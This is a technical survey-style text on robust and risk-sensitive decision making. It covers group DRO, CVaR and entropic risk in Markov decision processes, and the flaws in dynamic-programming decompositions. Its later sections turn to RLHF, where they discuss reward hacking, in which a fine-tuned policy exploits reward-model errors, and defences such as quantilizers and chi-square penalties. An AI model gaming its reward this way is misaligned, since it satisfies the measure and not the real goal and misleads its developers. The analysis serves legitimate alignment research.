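If the training data record which group each example belongs to, the adversary can reweight whole groups instead of individual examples, so every example in a group gets the same likelihood ratio. The best-known version, group DRO, minimises the largest average loss of any group. A mislabelled example no longer gets extra weight on its own, because its loss is averaged with those of the rest of its group.

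It now matters which groups the errors fall in, so the result about 0–1 loss no longer applies. The largest group error is 5% for classifier A above and 100% for B, so A is better under group DRO. Hu and colleagues study a milder version, in which the group shares stay within a divergence ball. For a small chi-square ball of radius r, the worst-case error is the average error plus √r times the standard deviation of error rates across groups. At r = 0.5 this gives 0.05 for A and 0.18 for B. If the adversary reweights individual examples instead, with the same radius, the worst-case error is 0.20 for A and 0.18 for B, so B is better.

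Hu and colleagues tested ERM and both kinds of reweighting with linear classifiers on eight data sets, grouping the examples by class. On four of these they also grouped the examples by subcategories within each class. They used a relative-entropy ball of radius 0.5 and averaged over 50 random splits of the data. Four of the twelve comparisons are below, with error rates in per cent:

| Data and groups | Average error, ERM | Average error, reweighting examples | Average error, reweighting groups | Worst case over groups, ERM | Worst case over groups, reweighting examples | Worst case over groups, reweighting groups |
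|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census records, by class | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letters, by class | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satellite images, by subcategory | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| MNIST digits, by subcategory | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

Reweighting groups gave a lower worst-case error than ERM in eleven of the twelve comparisons and practically tied with it in the twelfth. This was expected, since the method was trained for the same kind of shift on which it was judged. More surprisingly, reweighting examples gave a higher average error than ERM in all twelve comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. By the theorem on 0–1 loss, its worst-case error over reweightings of the examples therefore cannot have been lower than ERM's in any of them, even though it was trained on a robust version of the logarithmic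 loss.

Group DRO has limits even when the groups are known. A network that fits every example has zero loss in every group, and Zhai and colleagues cite a finding that group DRO is prone to overfitting under the 0–1 loss. The method also offers no particular protection to a group that nobody listed. It usually raises the average error, and for the letters in the table the increase is five percentage points.

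Collecting group labels for an entire training set can be expensive or legally awkward. Zhai and colleagues suggest collecting them for only a small validation set. Developers would train a collection of classifiers without group labels, then use the validation set to find the mixture of classifiers with the smallest worst-group error. Finding this mixture is a linear programme with one weight per classifier, so it involves estimating far fewer numbers than training a new network would.

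## Decisions made in sequence

So far each decision has led to a single loss, with nothing to learn between the choice and the outcome. A doctor who treats a patient over several months makes many decisions, learns from each response, and cares about the total harm. That total is still a random loss, so the equivalences between risk measures and worst-case expectations hold for it. But the plan with the lowest risk at the start may no longer have the lowest risk when the doctor reconsiders it halfway through.

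The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The state and the action determine an immediate loss and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a Markov policy uses only the current state. Many models discount future losses, multiplying a loss t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1.

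An agent who minimises the expected total loss can find the best policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. The value of a state is the immediate loss plus the expected value of the next state, minimised over the available actions.

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) surveys two ways to account for risk. A static criterion applies a risk measure once, to the total loss. A step-by-step criterion, also called recursive, iterated or nested, applies a risk measure at every step to the value of the next state, instead of taking its expectation.

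### A plan that the agent abandons

An agent who uses CVaR at α = 1/2 is about to see a fair coin tossed. On tails the loss is 0. On heads the agent must choose between a sure loss of 7 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 0 or 8.

| Choice after heads | CVaR before the coin | CVaR after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Gamble between 0 and 8 | 4 | 8 |

Before the toss, the gamble leads to a loss of 8 with probability 1/4, so the worst half of outcomes averages (8 + 0)/2 = 4. The sure loss occurs with probability 1/2, so it makes up the entire worst half. The agent therefore plans to gamble. After heads, the loss of 8 has probability 1/2 and makes up the entire worst half, so the agent takes the sure loss instead.

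This violates time consistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines the property roughly as the requirement that if two plans have the same immediate cost, and one is no riskier than the other from the next step onwards whatever happens, then it is also no riskier now. Here the two plans are equally risky after tails and the sure loss is less risky after heads, yet the gamble is less risky before the toss.

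An agent who foresees the change of mind should expect a score of 7 rather than 4, and would pay up to 3 beforehand to make the plan binding. Step-by-step CVaR avoids the conflict. After heads, the sure loss scores 7 and the gamble scores 8, and the scores are the same before the toss because heads fills the worst half. But the agent then always takes the sure loss, which is the worse plan by the original standard. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on if anyone can enforce the original plan.

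### Why entropic risk does not reverse

Let S be what the agent learns at the first step, and let ρ_λ(L|S) be the entropic risk of the total loss once S is known. An average over all outcomes equals the average of the conditional averages, so

ρ_λ(L) = λ log E_P[ E_P[exp(L/λ) | S] ] = λ log E_P[exp(ρ_λ(L|S)/λ)] = ρ_λ(ρ_λ(L|S)).

ρ_λ satisfies the tower property, so the static and step-by-step criteria give the same number. Since ρ_λ is also monotone, a plan with lower risk than another after every possible S cannot have higher risk now. The shift rule also lets the agent ignore past losses, because they add the same constant to every plan's risk.

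At λ = 5, the gamble scores 3.44 before the coin toss and 5.45 after heads, while the sure loss scores 4.64 and 7, so the agent prefers the gamble both times. When λ is below about 1.45, the agent prefers the sure loss both times.

The worst-case form of entropic risk has the same property because relative entropy adds up over steps. The likelihood ratio of a whole path is the product of the ratios at each step, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging under Q gives the chain rule:

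KL(Q,P) = KL for the first step + E_Q[KL for the second step, given the first].

For the gamble at λ = 5, the worst-case distribution raises the probability of heads to 0.75 and the probability of losing 8 after heads to 0.83. The relative entropy is 0.129 for the coin and 0.240 for the gamble. The gamble happens only after heads, which has a worst-case probability of 0.75, so the total is 0.129 + 0.75 × 0.240 = 0.309. After heads, the adversary's penalty is still 5 per unit of relative entropy, however much the coin's probabilities were changed, so it still chooses 0.83.

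A cap on relative entropy lacks this property. Before the coin toss, EVaR at α = 1/2 is 6.49 for the gamble and 7 for the sure loss. After heads, it is 8 for the gamble and still 7 for the sure loss, so the ranking reverses. An agent who recalculates after heads uses the full radius of log 2 again, although the original calculation used part of it to change the coin's probabilities.

### What discounting changes

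A fixed λ no longer guarantees consistency once the agent discounts future losses. Osogami (2012), in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, compares a 30% chance of paying $1,000 in one year with a 10% chance of paying $2,000 in two years. The yearly discount factor is 0.92 and λ is $1,000. Today the later payment has the lower entropic risk, $367 against $373. Just before the first year ends, with no new information, the later payment has an entropic risk of $425 and the earlier one $416, so the agent's preference reverses.

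The payments have grown by a factor of 1/0.92 relative to λ, which makes the agent more cautious about them. Raising λ by the same factor, to about $1,087, would bring the scores to $399 and $406 and preserve the original order. But then λ must rise every year, so the agent becomes steadily less cautious and the best action depends on the date as well as the state.

The alternative is to keep λ fixed and apply entropic risk at each step to the discounted value of what follows. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) reports that this guarantees an optimal policy that is deterministic and the same at every step. It also reports that applying entropic risk once to the discounted total may not give a time-consistent policy. With discounting, the two criteria generally give different scores.

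*RASR* (2022) lists three desirable properties of a risk measure: the score depends only on the distribution of the total, it has the tower property, and it obeys the scaling rule. Among convex risk measures, only the mean and the worst possible outcome have all three. Entropic risk does not obey the scaling rule, static CVaR lacks the tower property, and step-by-step CVaR depends on more than the distribution of the total.

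### An adversary with a fresh budget at each step

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent does not know the transition probabilities exactly and plans against an adversary who picks them from an uncertainty set. The set is rectangular if the adversary's choice in one state, at one step, leaves the options everywhere else unchanged. The agent can then still work backwards:

value of a state = min over actions of { immediate loss + max over Q of E_Q[value of the next state] }.

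For each action, Q ranges over the distributions of the next state that the set allows. The inner maximum over Q is a coherent risk measure of the value at the next state, so applying a coherent risk measure at each step gives the same solution as the rectangular robust problem.

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, proved this equivalence for certain coherent measures and showed that minimising expected exponential displeasure is equivalent to solving a robust problem with a relative-entropy penalty, as the chain rule suggests. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, established a connection with distributional robustness for much more general state spaces and unbounded losses, and proved that some Markov policy is optimal. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes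 Bäuerle and Glauner's later extension to spectral risk measures, which are fixed weighted averages of CVaRs.

This adversary is powerful. In the coin example, a cap of 2 at each step lets it make heads certain and then make the loss of 8 certain. If an agent tosses ten fair coins and loses 1 for each head, the mean loss is 5 and static CVaR at α = 1/2 is 6.23. Step-by-step CVaR is 10, because the adversary can double the probability of heads on every toss, making ten heads 1,024 times as likely as under P.

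Step-by-step scores also depend on when information arrives. In another example by Osogami, a journey takes 10 minutes in normal traffic, which has probability 0.9, and anything from 20 to 80 minutes in busy traffic. Its static CVaR at α = 1/2 is 18 minutes. If the traveller learns the traffic conditions before leaving, step-by-step CVaR is 21 minutes, even with no other route available. Knowing the conditions changes neither the journey nor its probabilities, so the higher figure is hard to defend as a measure of how bad the journey may be.

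### One budget for the whole path

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, found the adversary that corresponds to static CVaR. At step t, the adversary multiplies the probability of the transition that occurs by a factor δ_t. Along every path of T steps, the factors must satisfy

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α.

The largest expected total loss under this constraint equals the CVaR of the total loss at α. If α = 1/2, an adversary who doubles one probability cannot raise later probabilities along that path.

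The proof applies the earlier result for a single loss to paths. The product of the factors is the likelihood ratio of the path, so every permitted choice of factors gives a distribution over paths that satisfies CVaR's cap. Conversely, the adversary can produce any such distribution by choosing the right conditional probabilities at each step, but in general the factors must then depend on the whole history. Chow and colleagues write them as depending only on the current and previous states, but their proof uses every capped reweighting of the paths.

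In the coin example, the adversary can double the probability of heads, double the probability of losing 8 after heads, or multiply each by about 1.41. In each case, the path to a loss of 8 has probability 1/2, and the expected loss is 4. The result also explains the reversal, because an agent who recalculates CVaR after heads gives the adversary a new budget of 2.

Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that crosses a map with 80 obstacles and moves in a random direction 5% of the time. They computed a risk-neutral policy, which minimises the expected cost, and another policy that minimises CVaR at α = 0.11. They then moved about half the obstacles by one cell and ran each policy 400 times, using 20 altered maps. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was about 4% higher.

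That is a large gain in safety for a small sacrifice, though only on variations of a single map. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem, because moving an obstacle can make a collision possible where its probability was zero, which no multiplicative budget allows.

### Why the algorithm fails

To find their policies, Chow and colleagues used a decomposition of CVaR due to Pflug and Pichler. If the adversary multiplies the probability of the first state S by w(S), a budget of 1/(αw(S)) remains, which is the budget for CVaR at tail fraction αw(S). For a fixed policy,

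CVaR at α of L = max over w of E_P[ w(S) × (CVaR at αw(S) of L, given S) ],

where w averages 1 and never exceeds 1/α. This suggests an algorithm that treats the running tail fraction as part of the state and works backwards, choosing the best action for each combination of state and tail fraction. Chow and colleagues claimed that the algorithm finds the optimal policy to any desired accuracy if the grid of tail fractions is fine enough, and many later papers adopted it.

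Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the claim is false. Their counterexample has two equally likely states and α = 1/2. In state 1, a risky action loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 otherwise, while a safe action neither gains nor loses. In state 2, the agent always gains 10. The table treats gains as negative losses and gives the score of each action for several choices by the adversary:

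| Probability given to state 1 | Risky action | Safe action | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.4 | 14 | −6 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | −40 | 0 | −40 |

An action's CVaR is the largest score in its column, which is 14 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, so the best possible CVaR is 0. The algorithm instead computes the largest number in the last column, −4, which no policy achieves.

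The difference comes from the order of the choices. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds by choosing w, so the value is a minimum over policies of a maximum over w. The algorithm reverses the order and lets the agent choose an action after seeing w. But no real agent observes w, which is only part of a calculation. Moving second can only help the agent, so the reversed problem never overstates the risk but may understate it. The two orders give the same value if the problem has a saddle point, which earlier proofs had assumed. Both also give 4 in the coin example, so an algorithm that passes a few tests may still be wrong.

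Refining the grid cannot close this gap. In the counterexample, the risky and safe actions tie when the adversary chooses 0.6, and an algorithm that breaks the tie in favour of the risky action returns a policy with a CVaR of 14. The 2015 equivalence still holds because it concerns a fixed policy. The robot's results on the altered maps also stand, but its policy is no longer guaranteed to have had the lowest CVaR.

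A further problem with EVaR is that the decomposition Ni and Lai proposed in 2022 is wrong even for a fixed policy, as Hau and colleagues show. It gives each state a radius of log(1/α) − log w(S). By the chain rule, this respects the total budget, but the adversary can divide the remaining budget among the states in other ways, some of which are worse for the agent. For the coin gamble at α = 1/2, the formula gives 5.28, but the true value is 6.49. Hau and colleagues give a correct version that lets the adversary choose the division, but it works only for evaluating a policy. When the agent also optimises, the order of the choices matters again.

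### What still works

Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition does work for VaR. The agent divides α, the permitted probability of exceeding the threshold, among the states, and chooses the division and the policy that together allow the lowest threshold. Both choices are minimisations, so their order does not matter.

CVaR has the same advantage when written as a minimum over the threshold t. The agent can fix t and find the policy with the smallest expected excess over t, then compare values of t. For each t, this is an ordinary expected-loss problem if the state includes the loss accumulated so far. Bäuerle and Ott used this approach in 2011, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz extend the state in the same way for optimised certainty equivalents.

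In the coin example, the best t before the toss is 0. After heads, the expected excess over 0 is 4 for the gamble and 7 for the sure loss, so an agent who keeps t = 0 takes the gamble, as planned. The agent reverses the plan only after choosing t again. Even if the agent keeps t = 0, the plan still conflicts with CVaR as measured after heads.

The drawback is computational, because the accumulated loss can take a continuum of values over a wide range, while a tail fraction always lies between 0 and 1. This is largely why researchers preferred the faulty method. That method also seemed to offer a single policy for every starting α, but Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that no algorithm can guarantee such a policy.

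They use another example from Hau and colleagues, in which one state has three actions. Starting tail fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a running tail fraction of 0.5 in that state, but each requires a different action. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the running tail fraction can choose only one of these actions.

Godbout and Durand also identify exactly when the algorithm misjudges a policy. In the same example with a starting α of 0.5, the algorithm's policy takes action 2 if the running tail fraction is at most 0.5 and action 1 otherwise. The true worst case for action 2 puts all probability on the state where the agent takes it, which raises the running tail fraction to 1. At that level the policy prescribes action 1, so the algorithm leaves out this worst case and underestimates the policy's risk. The best action at this α is action 3. If a policy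 does not depend on the running tail fraction, this contradiction cannot arise, so the decomposition always evaluates the policy correctly.

They advise training a separate policy for each tail fraction of interest, as the method based on accumulated loss already requires. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* instead bases its learning method on step-by-step risk. This makes dynamic programming valid from the start, but the agent minimises a quantity other than the CVaR of the total loss.

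## Fine-tuning a language model under a relative-entropy penalty

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it too makes decisions in sequence. But the most common kind of fine-tuning rewards only the finished answer, so we can treat the whole answer as one decision, and the formula for entropic risk gives the best policy exactly. Unlike in earlier sections, the developer wants the expectation to be large, so the distribution that was the worst case there is now the goal of training.

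### The policy that training aims for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a reference policy, which is a language model that already gives reasonable answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe the usual procedure. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first answer to the second. Developers then train a policy π to maximise

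E_π(reward) − λKL(π,P),

where P is the reference policy's distribution of answers to a prompt. (Papers on RLHF write β for λ.) The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model learned its scores.

With the reward U in place of the loss, the Donsker-Varadhan identity shows that the maximum of this objective is λ log E_P[exp(U/λ)]. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(U/λ)/E_P[exp(U/λ)]. Training only approximates this policy, because it adjusts a neural network in small steps.

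Suppose the ten numbers in the running example are the rewards of ten equally likely answers. The tilted policy is then the same distribution as Ben's worst case. Just as the adversary shifted probability to large losses, training shifts it to answers with high rewards, including those whose rewards are high only because the reward model is wrong.

For example, suppose the answer with a reward of 10 is worthless and the other nine rewards are correct:

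| λ | Expected reward | Expected true quality | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.53 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 3.19 | 1.09 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 4.89 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 9.03 | 0.41 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 9.96 | 0.03 | 2.25 |

A light tilt helps a little, because it also favours the good answer with a reward of 5. A heavier tilt puts nearly all the probability on the mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which true performance also began to fall once relative entropy grew too large. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

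### Heavy-tailed reward error

The damage in the table is limited because the mistaken reward is only 10. We saw earlier that a relative-entropy ball can have an infinite worst case when losses are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues apply this to rewards. They write the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the model's error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0.

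If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with expected reward above M and relative entropy to the reference policy below ε.

The proof moves probability onto the tail, as in the earlier example of an infinite worst case. If the reference policy gives a reward above t with probability p(t), increasing that probability to c/t raises the expected reward by roughly c or more, and the relative entropy from the reference policy is at most (c/t) log(1/p(t)). In a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so this bound shrinks to zero as t grows, for any c.

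Suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 5. With t = 1,000, the policy gives an extreme answer once in 200 prompts, the expected reward rises by 7.5, and the relative entropy is about 0.07. With t = 1,000,000, the policy gives an extreme answer once in 200,000 prompts, and the expected reward still rises by 7.5, but the relative entropy falls to about 0.00014.

If the true quality V is light-tailed, the relative-entropy guarantee keeps its mean from rising much when the relative entropy is small. A policy can therefore have a very large expected reward while its expected quality is no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The result holds however X and V are related. It applies to language models because a model can produce any distribution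 over finished answers by giving each token the right conditional probability.

Light-tailed errors do no such damage if they are independent of quality. The tilt then splits into two factors, exp(V/λ) and exp(X/λ). If both factors have finite averages under P, V has the same distribution as if the developer had trained on V itself. The error adds to the relative entropy but does not lower expected quality. If V and X are normal with variances σ_V² and σ_X², the tilt raises expected quality by σ_V²/λ and expected error by σ_X²/λ. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected quality grows without limit as λ approaches zero if V has no upper limit and V and X are light-tailed and independent.

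In the table above, quality collapsed although every reward was bounded, because the error fell on a worthless answer. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and co-authors saw quality decline even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed reward and a fixed λ, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the training algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think reward and relative entropy would probably both grow, in which case quality might improve too. They expect quality to stay near its starting level if developers cap the relative entropy instead, but they support this only with an informal argument about a toy model.

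A model with a limit on answer length also has finitely many possible answers, so strictly speaking its reward cannot be heavy-tailed. The theorem is still relevant if the rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. Clipping the reward removes the problem but can create another, since a trading system with clipped profits would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a moderate one.

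### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters. They looked at the rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's rewards for random tokens were approximately normally distributed, and so were Starling's rewards for Llama's text. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

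Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also ran a search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like Llama, has a relative entropy of

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.35,

and its expected reward rises by only about 0.026. With the same relative entropy, a policy could instead sample from the best one in 630,000 of Llama's answers. The catastrophic policies therefore do not seem to be available through the sequences that this search found.

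This is decent evidence about two small models but weak evidence about reward models in general. A sample of 16,000 is too small to show what happens once in a million answers, and no search can cover more than a tiny part of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also measured the reward, which is the sum of the error X and the quality V, while the theorem about harmless errors concerns X and V separately. Large errors and large differences in quality could cancel in the sum, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

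### What each limit assumes about the error

A developer cannot observe X on every answer but may know something about its typical size under the reference policy. Each uncertainty set from the earlier sections turns such knowledge into a bound on the expected error of a trained policy. The distributions in the set are now the policies that the developer allows:

| Allowed policies | What the developer must know under P | Bound on the policy's expected error |
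|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio at most 1/q | Average of abs(X) is at most ε | ε/q |
| Chi-square divergence at most r | Average of X² is at most ε² | ε√(1 + r) |
| Relative entropy at most r | Average of exp(X/λ) is finite | λ log E_P[exp(X/λ)] + λr |

The first bound follows from the cap, the second from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the third from the relative-entropy guarantee. The assumption about rare, large errors becomes stronger with each row. In the example with tail probability 1/t³, giving probability 0.005 to rewards above 1,000 requires a relative entropy of about 0.07, a chi-square divergence of about 25,000, and a likelihood ratio of 5 million.

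The choice also matters when rewards are bounded. The policies below all have an expected reward of 4.3 on the ten answers, and each achieves this with the smallest possible divergence of its kind:

| Divergence | Probability of the answer with reward 10 | True quality if that answer is worthless | True quality if the answer with reward 5 is worthless instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.32 | 1.08 | 3.60 |
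| Chi-square | 0.30 | 1.30 | 3.43 |
| Largest likelihood ratio | 0.24 | 1.94 | 3.12 |

The cap does best when the mistake is in the highest reward, because it spreads probability over more answers, but it does worst when the mistake is in the second-highest. A cap is therefore most useful if the reward model's worst mistakes are likely to be among its highest scores, which is what developers usually fear.

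### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a decision rule based on a cap. It ranks actions by reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains her motive with the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash, because its objective does not account for crashes.

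A quantilizer for a language model can use the reference policy as its base distribution. Answers in the top fraction q then have a likelihood ratio of 1/q, and all other answers have a ratio of 0. This is the worst-case distribution for conditional value at risk, with rewards in place of losses and ties split in the same way. The quantilizer therefore has the highest expected reward of any policy whose likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/q.

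Now let C be a cost that the reward leaves out. The developer knows only that C is never negative and that the base distribution keeps its average low. Under the quantilizer,

E_Q(C) = E_P(wC) ≤ E_P(C)/q.

If the base distribution causes harm once in 10,000 answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 100. A rule that gives some answer a likelihood ratio above 1/q cannot guarantee an expected cost of at most E_P(C)/q for every C, because the cost might fall entirely on that answer. Among the rules that keep all ratios at or below 1/q, the quantilizer earns the most reward.

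The same cap limits how much the quantilizer can achieve. If the base model finds a brilliant proof once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in ten million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a related objection, that any power a quantilizer gains over the underlying model brings a matching increase in danger. It also points to the computing cost. The simplest way to get one answer from the top fraction q is to draw about 1/q answers and keep the best, so q = 0.001 requires about a thousand draws per answer. (This is only an approximation, since the best of a thousand draws may fall outside the top thousandth.)

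The objection is correct that the guarantee applies equally to good and bad rare outcomes. But a quantilizer still does better than a plain maximiser if moderately unusual answers are good enough and disasters are much rarer. In a task with many steps, the developer should apply the cap to the whole sequence, because caps on single steps multiply into a looser cap overall.

Kwa and colleagues studied how expected quality changes as q approaches zero, which they describe as keeping only answers above a rising reward threshold. If error and quality are independent, and the error has a regular heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than quality's, expected quality returns to the reference policy's level because the quantilizer selects answers mostly for their error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

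The paper also gives an example of why independence matters. Quality is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is unbiased. But as the threshold rises, expected quality approaches only 1 (the paper gives 0), because nearly all the highest rewards come from answers with large errors.

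### Chi-square penalties

Huang and colleagues note that developers fit a reward model to answers from the reference policy P, so a good fit means a small average squared error under P. By the second bound in the table, the chi-square divergence then limits the expected error under the trained policy. Relative entropy does not limit it in the same way, because a policy with a small relative entropy can still put too much probability on answers the training data never covered.

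They penalise half the chi-square divergence plus the relative entropy, both at price λ. The optimal likelihood ratio w then satisfies

w + log w = (reward − constant)/λ,

with a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When w is large, it grows roughly in proportion to the reward, while under relative entropy alone it grows exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, w is at most 1 + R/λ under the combined penalty, compared with a bound of exp(R/λ) under relative entropy. For R/λ = 10, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

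One of their examples shows the effect of the combined penalty when the data cannot reveal an error in the reward model. An ordinary answer has probability 1/2 and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers each have probability 1/2,000, with true rewards of 1 and 0, and all other answers have a reward of 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The reward model then cannot tell them apart and may assign 1 to the bad one and 0 to the good one. At λ = 0.05, a policy with only the relative-entropy penalty produces the bad answer 96% of the time. With the combined penalty, it produces the bad answer about 0.5% of the time and the ordinary answer more than 99% of the time.

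Huang and colleagues prove that with n comparisons and a suitable λ, their method falls short of any given policy by at most a multiple of √((1 + χ²)/n), where χ² is that policy's chi-square divergence from P. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, and the multiple grows exponentially with their range. For methods that use relative entropy alone, the guarantee depends on how far every candidate policy lies from P, not just the one being compared.

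The algorithm does not need a separate reward model. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO). Under a relative-entropy penalty, the difference between two answers' rewards is λ times the difference in log w, so developers can use DPO to fit the policy directly to people's comparisons. Huang and colleagues replace log w with w + log w. The log w term, which comes from relative entropy, is still needed because a chi-square penalty alone can give an answer zero probability, and then w no longer determines its reward.

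They compared the two methods by training a model with about a billion parameters to summarise online posts. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with a baseline, and the table gives the percentage that it preferred, averaged over three runs:

| λ | Passes through the data | Combined penalty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
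| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With the combined penalty, results degrade much less when λ is small or training is long. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same λ, which constrains the policy more strongly when it multiplies two divergences. The two methods' best results differ by at most one point, which is less than the standard error of either. The experiment therefore supports the claim about robustness, but it does not show that a well-tuned chi-square penalty gives better summaries.

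Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from even less information. Suppose the reward and true quality have a correlation of k > 0 under the reference policy. Subtract the mean from each, divide by its standard deviation, and call the results u and v. Then u = kv + e, where e has mean zero, is uncorrelated with v and has variance 1 − k². By the Cauchy-Schwarz argument for the chi-square ball, no policy at chi-square divergence χ² can raise the mean of e above √((1 − k²)χ²). Hence

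E_π(v) ≥ (1/k) × ( E_π(u) − √((1 − k²)χ²) ).

If the right-hand side is positive, true quality has improved, so the developer can confirm an improvement without measuring quality under the new policy. When the answer with reward 10 is worthless, the correlation in the running example is only 0.27. For the chi-square policy with an expected reward of 4.3, the inequality guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.15, and it actually rises by 0.30. The guarantee is weakest where it relies on an estimate of k, because a few rare answers with very large errors can change a correlation greatly without appearing in the sample used to estimate it.

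Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a language model, using a small reward model for the reward and a larger one as a stand-in for true quality. The reference policy had a true score of 16.37, and training with no penalty reduced it to 9.16. With the best λ for each, a chi-square penalty gave 16.94 and a relative-entropy penalty gave 16.81. Both penalties clearly prevented reward hacking, but the difference between them is smaller than the standard deviation of the relative-entropy results over five runs (0.27), so the test does not show which is better.

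For agents that take many steps, what the penalty measures can matter more than which divergence it uses. In a simulator where the agent doses insulin, small changes to each dose can add up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the choice of dose in each situation left true rewards slightly below the base policy's −72,600. Penalising changes in how often each combination of situation and dose occurs raised the true reward to −47,600 with chi-square and −48,900 with relative entropy. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because no later situations follow from it.

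### An adversary that chooses the reward

All these methods limit the policy and take the reward model's scores as given. A developer can also lower the reward for answers that the reward model is uncertain about. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) replaces each answer's single score with a probability distribution p over possible rewards. The distribution might come from an ensemble of separately trained reward models.

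An adversary then replaces p with another distribution Q and pays λ per unit of relative entropy. The resulting pessimistic reward is

min over Q of { E_Q(U) + λKL(Q,p) } = −λ log E_p[exp(−U/λ)].

This is the Donsker-Varadhan identity with −U as the loss, so the pessimistic reward is minus the entropic risk of −U. The adversary does best by tilting p towards low rewards. The developer replaces the usual reward with the pessimistic one and trains the policy as before.

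The formula connects three rules for combining ensemble scores that Coste and co-authors had compared in 2024. As with entropic risk, the limit for large λ is the mean and the limit for small λ is the worst outcome, which here is the lowest score. If p is normal, the pessimistic reward is exactly

mean − variance/(2λ),

which has the form of the third rule, the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Coste and co-authors had treated that multiple as a number to tune, but in this derivation λ determines it.

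Suppose five reward models give an answer the scores 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2. The mean is 6 and the variance is 4:

| λ | Pessimistic reward | Mean − variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 5.52 | 5.60 |
| 2 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| 0.4 | 2.64 | 1.00 |
| Towards 0 | 2 | No lower limit |

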